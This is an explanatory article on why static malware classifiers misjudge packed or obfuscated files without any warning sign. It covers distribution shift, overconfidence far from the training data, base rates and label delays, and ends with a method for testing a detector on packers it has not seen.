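# Distribution shift in intrusion detection: why obfuscated malware is misjudged without warning, and how to flag doubtful files

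## What a malware detector sees and what obfuscation hides

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors computers, or the traffic between them, for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds some. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology handbook *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, Scarfone and Mell sort these systems into four classes: network-based, wireless, network behaviour analysis and host-based. The first three all work on traffic, so two classes are enough for most purposes. A network-based system reads packets as they cross the network. A host-based system, such as antivirus software, runs on the machine it protects and examines the files and programs there. Obfuscated malware is mainly a problem for host-based systems because they have to judge files.

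Systems also differ in how they reach a verdict. A signature is a fixed description of something an analyst already knows to be malicious. It can be a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) or a pattern of bytes or text. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) reports that systems that match known attack patterns dominate in practice, although new attacks generally get past them. Raff and Nicholas (2020) note in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that signatures are also slow to write and narrow in scope. They cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to a single machine, so an unfamiliar hash is normal and means very little.

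A learned classifier starts from a large collection of files labelled "malicious" or "harmless". A training algorithm finds combinations of properties that separate the two, so the classifier can judge a file that nobody has examined. Writers often contrast signatures with "anomaly detection", which strictly means modelling normal activity and flagging departures from it. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for classifiers trained on both malicious and harmless files. Commercial products mix the methods. VirusTotal, which runs about 70 antivirus products on each file users upload, includes products based on signatures, hand-written rules of thumb and machine learning.

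### One file through the pipeline

Suppose an employee receives a Windows program as an e-mail attachment. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs from vendors' public documentation how a security product checks such a file on an endpoint, meaning a user's real computer or server. The product applies a chain of methods, and each one passes on only the files it could not classify.

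Blocklists and signatures come first because they need little computation and are rarely wrong about what they match. A static detector then classifies the stored file without running it. If either stage identifies the attachment as malware, the product stops it from running. If the stages classify it as harmless, it may run. If the result is unclear, the program still runs when the employee opens it, but a behavioural detector monitors its trace, the sequence of actions it performs, such as accessing files and starting processes. By then any malware is already active on a real machine, and the product can only limit the damage by quarantining the program, deleting files or alerting someone.

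Kaya and colleagues rule out running every unresolved file in a sandbox (a controlled machine for suspect programs) first for real-time protection because, although safer, it takes too long. Vendors do use sandboxes to collect traces for training, so the traces a behavioural detector is trained on differ from those it analyses in use.

The behavioural detector receives only the files that earlier stages had difficulty classifying, so its inputs are harder than those in an ordinary malware collection. If the static detector wrongly labels a file harmless and the product treats that verdict as conclusive, no later stage examines the file.

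### How a file becomes a list of numbers

The best-documented static detectors use the features of *EMBER*, a public dataset that describes 1.1 million Windows files and was released with the code that turns a file into numbers (Anderson and Roth, 2018). Windows programs follow the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers, which record details such as the processor type, the compilation time and where execution starts. Sections follow, with the program's code usually in one named .text. An import table lists the functions that the program uses from Windows and other libraries, for example to open a file or a network connection.

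EMBER records eight groups of features. Five require software that can read the PE format: general facts about the file, header fields, imported functions, exported functions (those the file offers to other programs), and the properties of each section. The other three can be computed from any file: a count of how often each byte value occurs, a table that relates byte values to local randomness, and statistics about readable text.

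Anderson and Roth print one record in full. The file occupies 33,334 bytes on disk and 45,056 in memory, imports 41 functions and has no digital signature. Its .text section has an entropy of 6.37. The file contains 170 readable strings, averaging about eight characters, and none begins with a web address.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are. If p_i is the share of bytes with value i, then H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which runs from 0 when every byte is the same to 8 when all 256 values are equally common. In *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues measured an average of about 6.2 for the code of ordinary Windows programs and gave 4.7 for English text. Compressed and encrypted data usually lie well above both.

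A classifier needs a list of the same length for every file, but one program may import three functions and another three hundred. EMBER handles this with the hashing trick. A fixed formula assigns each combination of library and function name to one of 1,024 positions in the list, and the number at that position records that the file imports a function assigned there. Because the length is fixed, two unrelated functions can share a position. Library names get a separate 256 positions, and exported functions get 128. The byte counts and the randomness table each fill another 256. The table is computed from a 2,048-byte window that moves through the file 1,024 bytes at a time.

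The original list has 2,351 numbers, and a later version has 2,381. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 2,568, adding details of digital signatures, traces of the compiler and 88 kinds of warning that the file-reading software can issue about a malformed file. None of the versions follows the program's instructions in order. The classifier works from a summary of the file, and two programs that do very different things can have similar summaries.

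### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Anderson and Roth trained a set of 100 small decision trees on these lists. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a file ("is this number above 0.4?") and adds an amount to a running total. A final step converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, usually written τ, and the detector labels a file malicious if its score is at least τ and harmless otherwise.

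With τ at 0.871, the results on 200,000 test files were roughly these:

| | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 malicious files | 93,000 caught | 7,000 missed |
| 100,000 harmless files | under 100 false alarms | over 99,900 passed |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malware that the detector catches, here 93%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags, here just under 0.1%. Lowering the threshold raises both. When Anderson and Roth allowed an FPR of 1%, the TPR rose above 98%. A TPR means little without the FPR, so researchers quote them together, as in "TPR at 1% FPR" or "at 0.1% FPR". On newer files in six formats, Joyce and colleagues obtained a TPR of 94.48% at 1% FPR with a similar type of model. The 2018 figures are also somewhat higher than they would be on files that are harder to classify. Anderson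 and Roth kept a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it, and as harmless only if none had, and they call the dataset relatively easy for that reason.

Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the label it chose. If we read the score as a probability of malice, a file that scores 0.98 is labelled malicious with confidence 0.98, and a file that scores 0.03 is labelled harmless with confidence 0.97. A strict threshold can give a file the less probable label. At τ = 0.871, for example, a file that scores 0.80 is labelled harmless with a confidence of only 0.20. Such files are easy to flag for a second look because their confidence is low. A malicious file that scores 0.03 is harder to flag because it is labelled harmless with high confidence.

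The table also relies on an unstated assumption that half of all files are malicious. Suppose instead that one file in a thousand is malicious, and that a company scans a million files. With the same TPR and FPR, the detector catches 930 of the 1,000 malicious files and raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,000, so roughly half of its alarms are wrong.

### The training distribution and three ways to leave it

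Let x stand for a file's list of numbers and y for its label. The training files come from a joint distribution p(x, y), the training distribution, which determines what files look like and how often each kind is malicious. Anderson and Roth state the usual premise that a well-built model generalises to new files whose features and labels follow a similar distribution.

For malware, this premise is doubtful from the start. Raff and Nicholas observe that nobody can draw a random sample of all possible programs. Researchers have often taken their harmless files from a fresh installation of Windows, and some of the resulting models learned to classify files as harmless if they contained the words "Microsoft Windows" and as malware otherwise.

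Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the chance that a file with given features is malicious, stays the same. A new compiler that gives every program unfamiliar header values can have this effect. Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change while the files within each class look as they did before. Moving from the half-malicious test set to the company with one malicious file in a thousand is a pure case. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. If only criminals use a certain packer, its traces in a file are strong evidence of malware, but they become much weaker evidence once game publishers adopt the packer.

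Obfuscation can cause more than one of these at once. When malware authors adopt a new packer, their files move to values of x that the training data hardly covered, which is a change in p(x). If makers of harmless software adopt it too, the likelihood that a file with those values is malicious can keep changing after the detector has learned them.

Security researchers tend to call all of this "concept drift". Joyce and colleagues apply the term to the evolution of malware in general. Raff and Nicholas apply it to any change in the population of files, including changes caused by new compilers and by libraries falling out of use. Vieira and colleagues use it for malware features that evolve faster than static detectors adapt. Only some of these changes are concept shift in the narrow sense. The distinction matters because a change in class proportions may need only a new threshold, whereas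 a change in what the features mean needs freshly labelled files. A vendor who promises protection against concept drift should be able to say which kind of change the product was tested on.

### What each kind of obfuscation removes

Obfuscation changes a program's form while keeping what it does, so that people and software find it harder to analyse. Mantovani and colleagues draw a useful line within it. In a packed file the original code is present but cannot run as stored, because the packer has compressed, encrypted or otherwise transformed it, and an added routine restores it in memory at run time. In the other main case the code is rewritten in a more confusing form but can still run as it stands. (They keep the word "obfuscation" for this second case, though its common meaning covers both.)

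Packing affects nearly every EMBER feature group. The readable strings of the original program disappear into the packed block. *SoK* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015) reports that packers commonly erase the import table and rebuild it at run time. The 1,024 positions for imported functions then describe what the packer imports and hardly anything about the program inside. Section names, sizes and entropy change as well. In an example on the security wiki aldeid, a file is packed with UPX, a free and very common packer. Its first section takes up no space on disk and has an entropy of 0, since it only reserves memory for the restored program. The second section holds the packed data and has an entropy of 7.87.

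Some information about the original program can survive packing. For *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues applied nine available packers to tens of thousands of programs. Five packers always kept the Rich header, which records the compiler and components used to build a program, and the other four removed it from 70 to 80% of files. Most packers also left recognisable remains of archive files stored among the program's resources. Whether a detector can use such traces depends on its feature list. The 2018 version of EMBER does not record the Rich header, but the current version does.

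High entropy is a popular but unreliable test for packing. Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious files whose entropy stayed below 7 throughout, the level under which common tools assume that a file is not packed. They found that more than 30% were packed.

How much encryption hides depends on how strong it is and how much of the file it covers. Compression and weak encryption leave statistical traces of the original. Strong encryption of the whole program leaves a static detector with little beyond the wrapper, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that a classifier could not then tell harmless programs from malicious ones. When a program encrypts only its data, its strings disappear from the features, but its code and often its imports stay visible.

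Polymorphism means that a program's stored bytes differ from one copy to the next. Signatures depend on a hash or a fixed run of bytes, and neither has to recur across copies. Aggregate features such as section sizes or the list of imports may change much less, which is a large part of the appeal of learned classifiers. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a VirusTotal figure of more than 680,000 new files a day, some of them repacked copies of old programs with identical behaviour.

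Source-level obfuscation changes a program's source code before compilation, and similar methods rewrite the compiled code. *Marvolo* (2022), a paper on enlarging the training data of malware detectors, gives examples of instructions that cancel each other out and conditions whose outcome never varies, taken from real malware families in the EMBER collection. These alter the order of instructions, the apparent paths through the program and the size of the code, but leave imports, resources and much of the text alone unless the malware author disguises them separately. EMBER's features don't capture the sequence of instructions, so such changes affect them only indirectly, through sizes, byte counts and entropy. A detector built on short runs of instructions is more exposed to these changes.

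A behavioural detector works better against all of these methods, because hiding a program's contents does not by itself hide the files it opens or the connections it makes. When Aghakhani and colleagues compared packed programs with their originals in a sandbox, 94.56% of the packed programs behaved the same way. But malware can check whether it is running in a sandbox and withhold its malicious actions, in which case the trace does not include them.

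### How deep packing goes

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues sort packers into six types by how hard it is to recover the original code. A Type I packer, such as UPX, restores the program with a single routine and then starts it. Type II packers use several routines in a row, each restoring the next. In Type III, the routines also loop back to earlier ones, but the packer and program still run separately. In Type IV, some of the packer's code runs interleaved with the program, but the entire original code is still in memory at some point. Type V packers restore the program piece by piece as it needs each part, and Type VI packers expose only one fragment at a time.

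For a defender, the important difference is between Type IV and Type V. Up to Type IV, a memory dump taken at the right moment contains the whole program. From Type V on, an analyst has to assemble the program from pieces, and parts that never ran may be missing. The type matters much less to a static detector, which always has only the outermost layer to work from.

The two hardest types seem to be rare. When Aghakhani and colleagues ran the grading tool on their collection of real files, it detected unpacking in 34,044 of them. Type III made up 89% of these, and Types IV to VI together made up less than half a percent. The Type III share may be somewhat inflated, because the tool assigns that grade by default when it cannot separate the packer's code from the program's. Complexity is also a poor sign of malice, since Type III accounts for 88% of the packed harmless files and 90% of the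 packed malicious ones.

### Why "packed" cannot mean "malicious"

Packing began as a way to save disk space, and software companies still use it to shrink downloads, protect their code from copying and enforce licences. Aghakhani and colleagues examined three years of files from a commercial security vendor's customers and found packing in about 75% of malicious files and, in the worst case, 50% of harmless ones. They consider both figures lower bounds. An earlier study they cite, of three million web downloads in 2014, found known packers in 58% of malicious and 54% of harmless files.

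The gap is smaller still in a recent dataset. Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) examined 100,000 files of each class for *ViPER*, a detector that classifies images made from a file's bytes, and counted 76.20% of the malware and 73.08% of the harmless files as packed. The labels come from Detect-It-Easy, a tool that looks for the marks of known packers, and the count includes installers and copy-protection tools, which raises the total for ordinary software. The same tool recognised no known packer in the low-entropy malware of Mantovani and colleagues, so it probably misses many custom packers. The 2020 and 2026 figures use different definitions, so they do not show that packing has become more common in harmless software.

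Calling every packed file malicious would be a poor rule on either set of figures. On the 2026 data, it would have a TPR of 76% at an FPR of 73%, and would be right on 52% of a balanced test set, barely better than chance. In the company where one file in a thousand is malicious, knowing that a file is packed would raise the probability that it is malicious from 0.100% to 0.104%. On the older figures, with half of the harmless files packed, the probability would rise to 0.15%. A classifier can still learn this rule during training if its harmless examples are mostly unpacked, and Aghakhani and colleagues found signs of it in all six commercial machine-learning products they tested.

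## Why the detector can be wrong and give no sign of it

A silent failure is a wrong verdict given with enough confidence that the organisation accepts it without review. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) note in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* that distribution shift degrades malware detectors in this way, without users noticing. Two common conditions must coincide for a silent failure to occur. The classifier must give a confident answer about a file it has no good basis for judging, and the organisation must lack any other information that would contradict the answer.

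### What training settles and what it leaves open

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training files. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which averages to −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) over N files, where p(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the correct label of file i. Confident errors raise this loss sharply. A file whose correct label gets a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, while one whose correct label gets 0.01 adds 4.6.

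The loss is summed over only the training files. If no training file resembles a given combination of features, two models can give opposite answers for that combination and still have the same loss. The answer then depends on the form of the model and the details of training, not on any evidence about such files.

The format of the output adds to the problem. In the detectors that Li and colleagues examined, a network computes the probability that a file is malicious, and the probability that it is harmless is 1 minus that number. These two labels cover every file, but no output shows that the model has learned too little about a file to classify it. The nearest available answer is 0.5, which the model also gives when it has been trained on thousands of similar files and half were malicious. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, anything that lowers the first raises the second, so a file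 with hidden contents can get the same score as one whose contents are visible and harmless.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper, adds an extra class to a neural network and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot become arbitrarily high far from the training data. The two-class detectors described so far have no such class.

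### How different models extend their answers

A linear model, such as logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the bias is −3, file size has a weight of 0.1 per megabyte, and no training file exceeded 10 MB. Size then added at most 1 to the total during training. For a harmless 500 MB installer, size adds 50. If its other features add nothing, the total is 47, and the model's estimated probability that the installer is malicious is within 10⁻²⁰ of 1, although the model was never trained on a file that large. The total becomes more extreme as files get further from the training data in almost any direction.

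Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* that a decision tree, by contrast, divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and gives every file in a box the same answer, namely the share of each class among the training files that fell there. The outermost boxes extend without limit. If the last test on size is "larger than 10 MB?" and 39 of the 40 training files that passed it were malicious, a file of 11 MB and a file of 500 MB both get a 0.975 probability of being malicious. The same applies to the summed output of the trees used with EMBER, so their confidence neither rises nor falls beyond the last split.

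The best-known result concerns ReLU networks, neural networks whose units compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence in some class as close to 1 as desired. The argument has three steps:

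1. For any fixed pattern of units at zero and units above zero, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and it is linear within each.
2. As α grows, the point αx moves outwards along a straight line. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
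3. In that region the output for class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, and the conversion to probabilities turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

The theorem needs only a mild condition, that no region assigns identical weights to two classes. Hein and colleagues also tested it by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until trained networks classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of objects and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

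Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not fix this problem. It divides all the outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, but the lead of the winning class still grows without limit. Refusing to decide when confidence is low also fails, because confidence on these inputs is high. Hein and colleagues show that the behaviour is avoidable in principle. A radial basis function network, which computes its outputs from an input's distance to the training points, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those points.

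The theorem does not prove that a packed file will get a confident verdict, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and packing mostly produces unusual combinations of ordinary values. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Some file features are also limited, such as the share of bytes with a given value, which cannot exceed 1. Others, such as sizes, can become very large unless the developer caps or rescales them. The theorem does show that nothing in the design of such a network makes confidence fall as files become less familiar. Measurements on ordinary images also suggest that confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs. The network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on house numbers, which belong to none of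 the ten kinds.

There is also evidence that a network's output can show when an input is unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards a constant. In classification, that constant was close to the class proportions in the training data, which is the best answer a model can give without using its input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, which lets the network's built-in constants dominate the result. If malware detectors behaved the same way, one trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files would drift towards 0.5 on unfamiliar files, which is easy to flag. However, the eight datasets contain images and text, not programs, and the researchers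 found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network, which malware authors have good reason to produce.

The little direct evidence on packed programs is mixed. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, a 2025 paper, applied two image-recognition networks to images made from the bytes of packed programs. DenseNet121 became less confident, with many confidence values between 70 and 90%, while VGG16 stayed highly confident on most files. VGG16 also remained fairly accurate, so its confidence was largely justified, but the comparison shows that a packer's effect on confidence depends on the network as well as the packer. A buyer cannot infer this effect from the type of model and has to test for it.

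### One model, three different errors

A constructed example shows how one model can respond to packing in three ways. The model is a logistic regression with a bias of −3. Suspicious imports add 4 to the total, z, and suspicious strings add 2. The model converts z into a probability of malice with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

An unpacked malicious file with both features has z = −3 + 4 + 2 = 3, so p = 0.953, and the model detects it. Packing then hides the imports and strings. What happens next depends on the weight that training gave to the marks of the packer itself:

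| Weight of the packer | Total for the packed file | Probability of malice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 | confident miss |
| +3 | 0 | 0.5 | ambiguous output |
| +6 | 3 | 0.953 | detection, but harmless packed files get the same score |

With a weight of 0, the model labels the malicious file harmless with a confidence of 0.953, the same confidence it had when it detected the unpacked version. An operator who sends verdicts for review only when their confidence is below 0.9 therefore reviews neither verdict, and no other cut-off would send the wrong one for review while accepting the correct one.

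With a weight of +3, the evidence for and against cancels out, and any sensible referral rule flags the file. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, illustrate the danger of new obfuscation with a similar case, in which a model scores a ransomware variant as 55% harmless and 45% malicious. Such cases are manageable because the model's low confidence shows that the file is doubtful.

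With a weight of +6, the model detects the file for a poor reason, since every file from that packer scores at least 0.953, even a harmless game with no suspicious features. Any visible suspicious features raise the score further. The organisation will at least learn of these errors, because false alarms reach an analyst or annoy a user.

The weight reflects how often malicious and harmless files in the training data used the packer. A weight of +3 multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by e³, or about 20. For an uncommon packer, training would produce roughly that weight if the packer were 20 times as frequent among malicious training files as among harmless ones with otherwise similar features. A weight of +6 corresponds to a ratio of about 400. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) reports that real training sets are unbalanced in this direction. A packer absent from the training data has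 no weight of its own, so the model scores its files using the weights for similar-looking headers and sections, which could produce any row of the table.

Commercial products show the same spread. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, applied the same two obfuscation tools to ransomware and to two harmless programs, a sorting routine and a text editor, and submitted the results to VirusTotal. About three quarters of the products flagged at least some of the obfuscated harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Some products had no false alarms but also missed most of the malware. The test dates from 2019 and is small, with 120 malicious files made from four originals and 80 harmless files made from two, but it shows that several well-known products gave heavy weight to obfuscation itself.

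### Unfamiliar files and erased evidence

Obfuscation can leave a classifier without a sound basis for judging a file in two ways, which call for different remedies. It can make the file unlike anything in the training data. The features still differ between malicious and harmless files of this kind, but the classifier had no examples from which to learn the difference. Obfuscation can also make malicious and harmless files produce the same features. Strong encryption of the whole program comes close to this, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that their classifier could no longer separate the two classes when it was used.

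When the evidence is hidden, a detector can do no better than the base rate, which is the share of malicious files among all files that look the same. Suppose that a company receives 100,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious. One in ten of both the malicious and the harmless files arrives in a wrapper that looks identical whatever it contains, so 10 of the wrapped files are malicious and 9,990 are harmless. An ideal detector gives each wrapped file a 0.001 probability of being malicious and labels it harmless with 99.9% confidence. The detector misses all ten malicious files, but it is perfectly calibrated because it is right about these files 99.9% of the time.

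Better confidence estimates cannot solve this. The 10,000 files have identical features, so any score computed from those features is also identical and cannot rank the ten malicious files above the rest. The organisation can refer all of the wrapped files, a random sample, or none. To do better, it needs other information, such as the results of running the files in a sandbox.

The 0.047 in the logistic example has a different cause. The model learned from unpacked files, where the absence of suspicious imports was evidence that a program was harmless. In a packed file the imports are missing whatever the program does, so their absence is not evidence either way, and the correct probability depends on how often files from that packer are malicious. It could be far above 0.047 or, in the company described above, far below it. If the training set was half malicious, the operator also has to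 correct the scores for the lower base rate before reading them as probabilities.

### A limit on error under distribution shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an inequality that separates the reasons for failure. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution met in use the target, T. Let h be the trained classifier, ε_S(h) its error rate on the source and ε_T(h) its error rate on the target. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method could have produced. Leaving out a correction for estimating the distance from finite samples, the bound is

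ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the error on familiar data, which developers measure with an ordinary test set. An excellent score on that test set means this term is small, but the other two can still be large.

The second term, d, measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the source files and some fraction of the target files. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2. Disagreement is the right measure because two classifiers can agree on every training file and still give opposite verdicts on packed ones, in which case the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

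Estimating the distance requires files from both distributions but no malware labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler version of the distance by training a classifier to tell source files from target files, adding its error rates on the two groups, subtracting the sum from 1 and doubling the result. If the classifier errs on 10% of each group, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Half of that is 0.8, and with a distance that large the bound guarantees only that the detector's error will not exceed roughly 80%.

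The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error (source error plus target error) that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, so we have no reason to expect training on the source to produce one that works on the target.

Packed files with unfamiliar features increase the distance. A classifier that handles both the old files and the newly packed ones may well exist, in which case λ stays small, but training had no examples that would lead to it. If packing instead erases the features that separate malicious files from benign ones, λ itself increases. For example, if all the packed files in a test have the same features and half are malicious, every classifier is wrong on half of them, so λ is at least 0.5 however much training data the developer collects.

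A new kind of wrapper can increase both terms, but λ can also grow while the distance barely changes. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, give the example of a new malware family whose features are indistinguishable from those of harmless applications. Its files resemble the training data, so a monitor that compares incoming files with that data would find nothing unusual. This is concept shift at familiar values of x. The same paper by Ben-David and colleagues also gives a simpler bound, with a separate term for such changes in labelling. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls these changes "posterior drift" to distinguish them from covariate shift.

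The inequality is a weak guarantee in practice. It gives only an upper limit on error, so a large distance means that a detector may fail, but some will still work well on very different files. It also covers only the overall error rate. When malware is rare, this rate can be low even if the detector misses all of it. In the company where one file in a thousand is malicious, a detector that labelled every file harmless would have an error rate of only 0.1%, well within a bound of 1%. To apply the reasoning to missed malware, an auditor should use a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, or look at the malicious files separately.

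### Uncertainty from missing data and from overlapping classes

Researchers call the uncertainty in these two situations epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Li and colleagues describe it as low where training examples are dense and high where they are sparse. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data or from overlapping classes, where files with the same features have different labels. Yumlembam and colleagues add that better models or more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas aleatoric uncertainty cannot be reduced.

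"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the features the detector has. A behavioural detector may easily tell apart two packed files that a static detector cannot.

The distinction determines what a defender should do about a doubtful file. If the cause is a lack of data, analysts can label some files from the new packer and the developer can retrain the model. Later files of that kind may then not need referral. If the classes overlap, retraining on the same features only makes the base rate more accurate, and every such file will still need to be analysed by some other method.

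A single probability does not show which case applies. A static detector might give 0.5 to one file because 1,000 similar training files were evenly divided, and 0.5 to another because it had seen no similar files and its weights happened to cancel out. Telling the two apart requires more than one number per file, such as the outputs of several independently trained models. Both kinds of uncertainty can also accompany a confident output. In the wrapper example, the classes overlap completely, yet the correct confidence is 99.9% because malware is so rare.

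### Why the organisation does not notice

When the detector misses an intrusion, it raises no alert that someone could investigate, as they could with a false alarm. The detector's own records show only one more file with a low score among tens of thousands of others.

The number of alerts is a poor substitute measure. Take the company with 100,000 files a day, of which 0.1% are malicious, and a detector with an FPR of 1%. The 99,900 harmless files produce 999 false alarms a day. Now suppose that malware authors adopt a packer that the detector handles badly, and its TPR falls from 95% to 20%:

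| | TPR 95% | TPR 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 95 | 20 |
| Malicious files missed | 5 | 80 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Total alerts | 1,094 | 1,019 |

The number of missed files has risen sixteenfold, but the number of alerts has fallen by only about 7%. A slightly quieter working day or a small change in the harmless files would cause the same drop. A rise in the FPR from 1% to 1.075% would cancel it completely. A stricter threshold makes the loss easier to see. At an FPR of 0.1% and the same two TPRs, alerts would fall from 195 to 120, or by 38%.

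A company that investigates all its alerts can also count confirmed detections, which fall from 95 to 20 a day. But it cannot tell from this count that the detector has failed. If the number of attacks had dropped to 21 a day and the TPR had stayed at 95%, the count would also be 20. Calculating the TPR requires the total amount of malware, including what the detector missed, and investigating alerts does not reveal that total.

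Random checks of the files that passed would reveal the detector's misses, but they would take a lot of work. At a TPR of 20%, the detector passes 98,981 files a day, of which 80 are malicious. An analyst who picks files at random would examine about 1,240 of them for each missed one. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) describes the analyst who labels files as the bottleneck of the learning process. Most passed files therefore never get an independent label.

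When files do get labels, the labels arrive late. Ceschin and colleagues cite research in which antivirus labels took 20 or 30 days to settle after a new threat appeared. In the example, the detector would miss 2,400 malicious files in 30 days. *SEED* (2026), a method for updating detectors, assumes that labels can take from weeks to several months to settle, and tests delays of 1, 3 and 11 months before new files enter its store of training examples. *ADAPT* (2025), another updating method, avoids part of the wait by training on the detector's own predictions as provisional labels. That can help with gradual change, but a malicious file that the detector confidently judged harmless would enter the training data labeled as harmless.

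Waiting does not fully solve this, because verdicts keep changing. Zhu and colleagues had VirusTotal scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Over half of the changes in individual products' verdicts reversed the next day, and waiting longer did not guarantee stable labels. Labelling a file malicious only when a moderate number of products flagged it, such as five or more, gave much steadier results. *LAMDA* (2025) documents verdicts on Android applications changing in both directions as antivirus products receive updates. Yet of 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 relied on a single set of scan results.

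Labels that stay the same over time can still be wrong, and they can be wrong on the same files as the detector. Most organisations don't have analysts examine every file, so they take labels from antivirus products, which have to deal with the same packers and often use similar features. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six products whose verdicts over time were almost identical on 98% of files, and a group of four, from three companies, for which the figure was 97%. Because products are not independent of one another, agreement among five of them may be little more evidence than a single verdict. *AndroTruth* (2025) makes a similar point about malware family names: tools that combine several products' answers may pass on a shared error instead of correcting it.

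*EMBER2024* shows how much a test score can depend on which malicious files are included. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five antivirus products with no known business ties to each other detected it, and harmless if none did when VirusTotal scanned it again at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the files in between, which removes many of the hardest cases. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first but enough detected later. On the ordinary test set, their classifier scored 0.9971 for the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of how much malware it catches and how many of its alarms are right, where 1 is perfect. With the initially missed files as the malicious class, it scored 0.5722.

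Some of that drop is an artefact of class imbalance, because this second test had far fewer malicious files than harmless ones, which by itself lowers the measure. But imbalance cannot be the main reason, because the same classifier scored 0.8992 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, where the imbalance was even greater. The files that antivirus products had missed were also unusually hard for a classifier trained on antivirus labels.

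Those 6,315 files are the ones whose labels the products eventually corrected. A malicious file that every product still missed at the second scan counts as harmless in the dataset. If it is in the training set, the classifier learns from it as an example of harmless software, and if it is in the test set, the evaluation counts letting it through as correct.

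## Testing a detector on packers it has not seen

An ordinary test set comes from the same collection as the training set, so it contains the same packers. A good score shows that the detector can handle those packers, but is little evidence of how it will handle a new one. The developer can test this directly by removing every file from one packer from the training data, training the detector on the rest, and testing it on the removed files. These files are already labeled, so the developer doesn't have to wait for antivirus verdicts to settle.

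### How to run the test

1. Record which packer produced each file. Identification tools recognise only packers that someone has already described. When Aghakhani and colleagues ran several such tools on real files, the tools named a packer for 9,448, about a fifth of the 46,328 files that the team classed as packed. It is more reliable to take labelled programs, pack them with known packers, and keep a record that links each copy to its original. All copies of a program should go on the same side of the split between training and test files. Otherwise the detector may recognise the program by whatever traces the packers leave.

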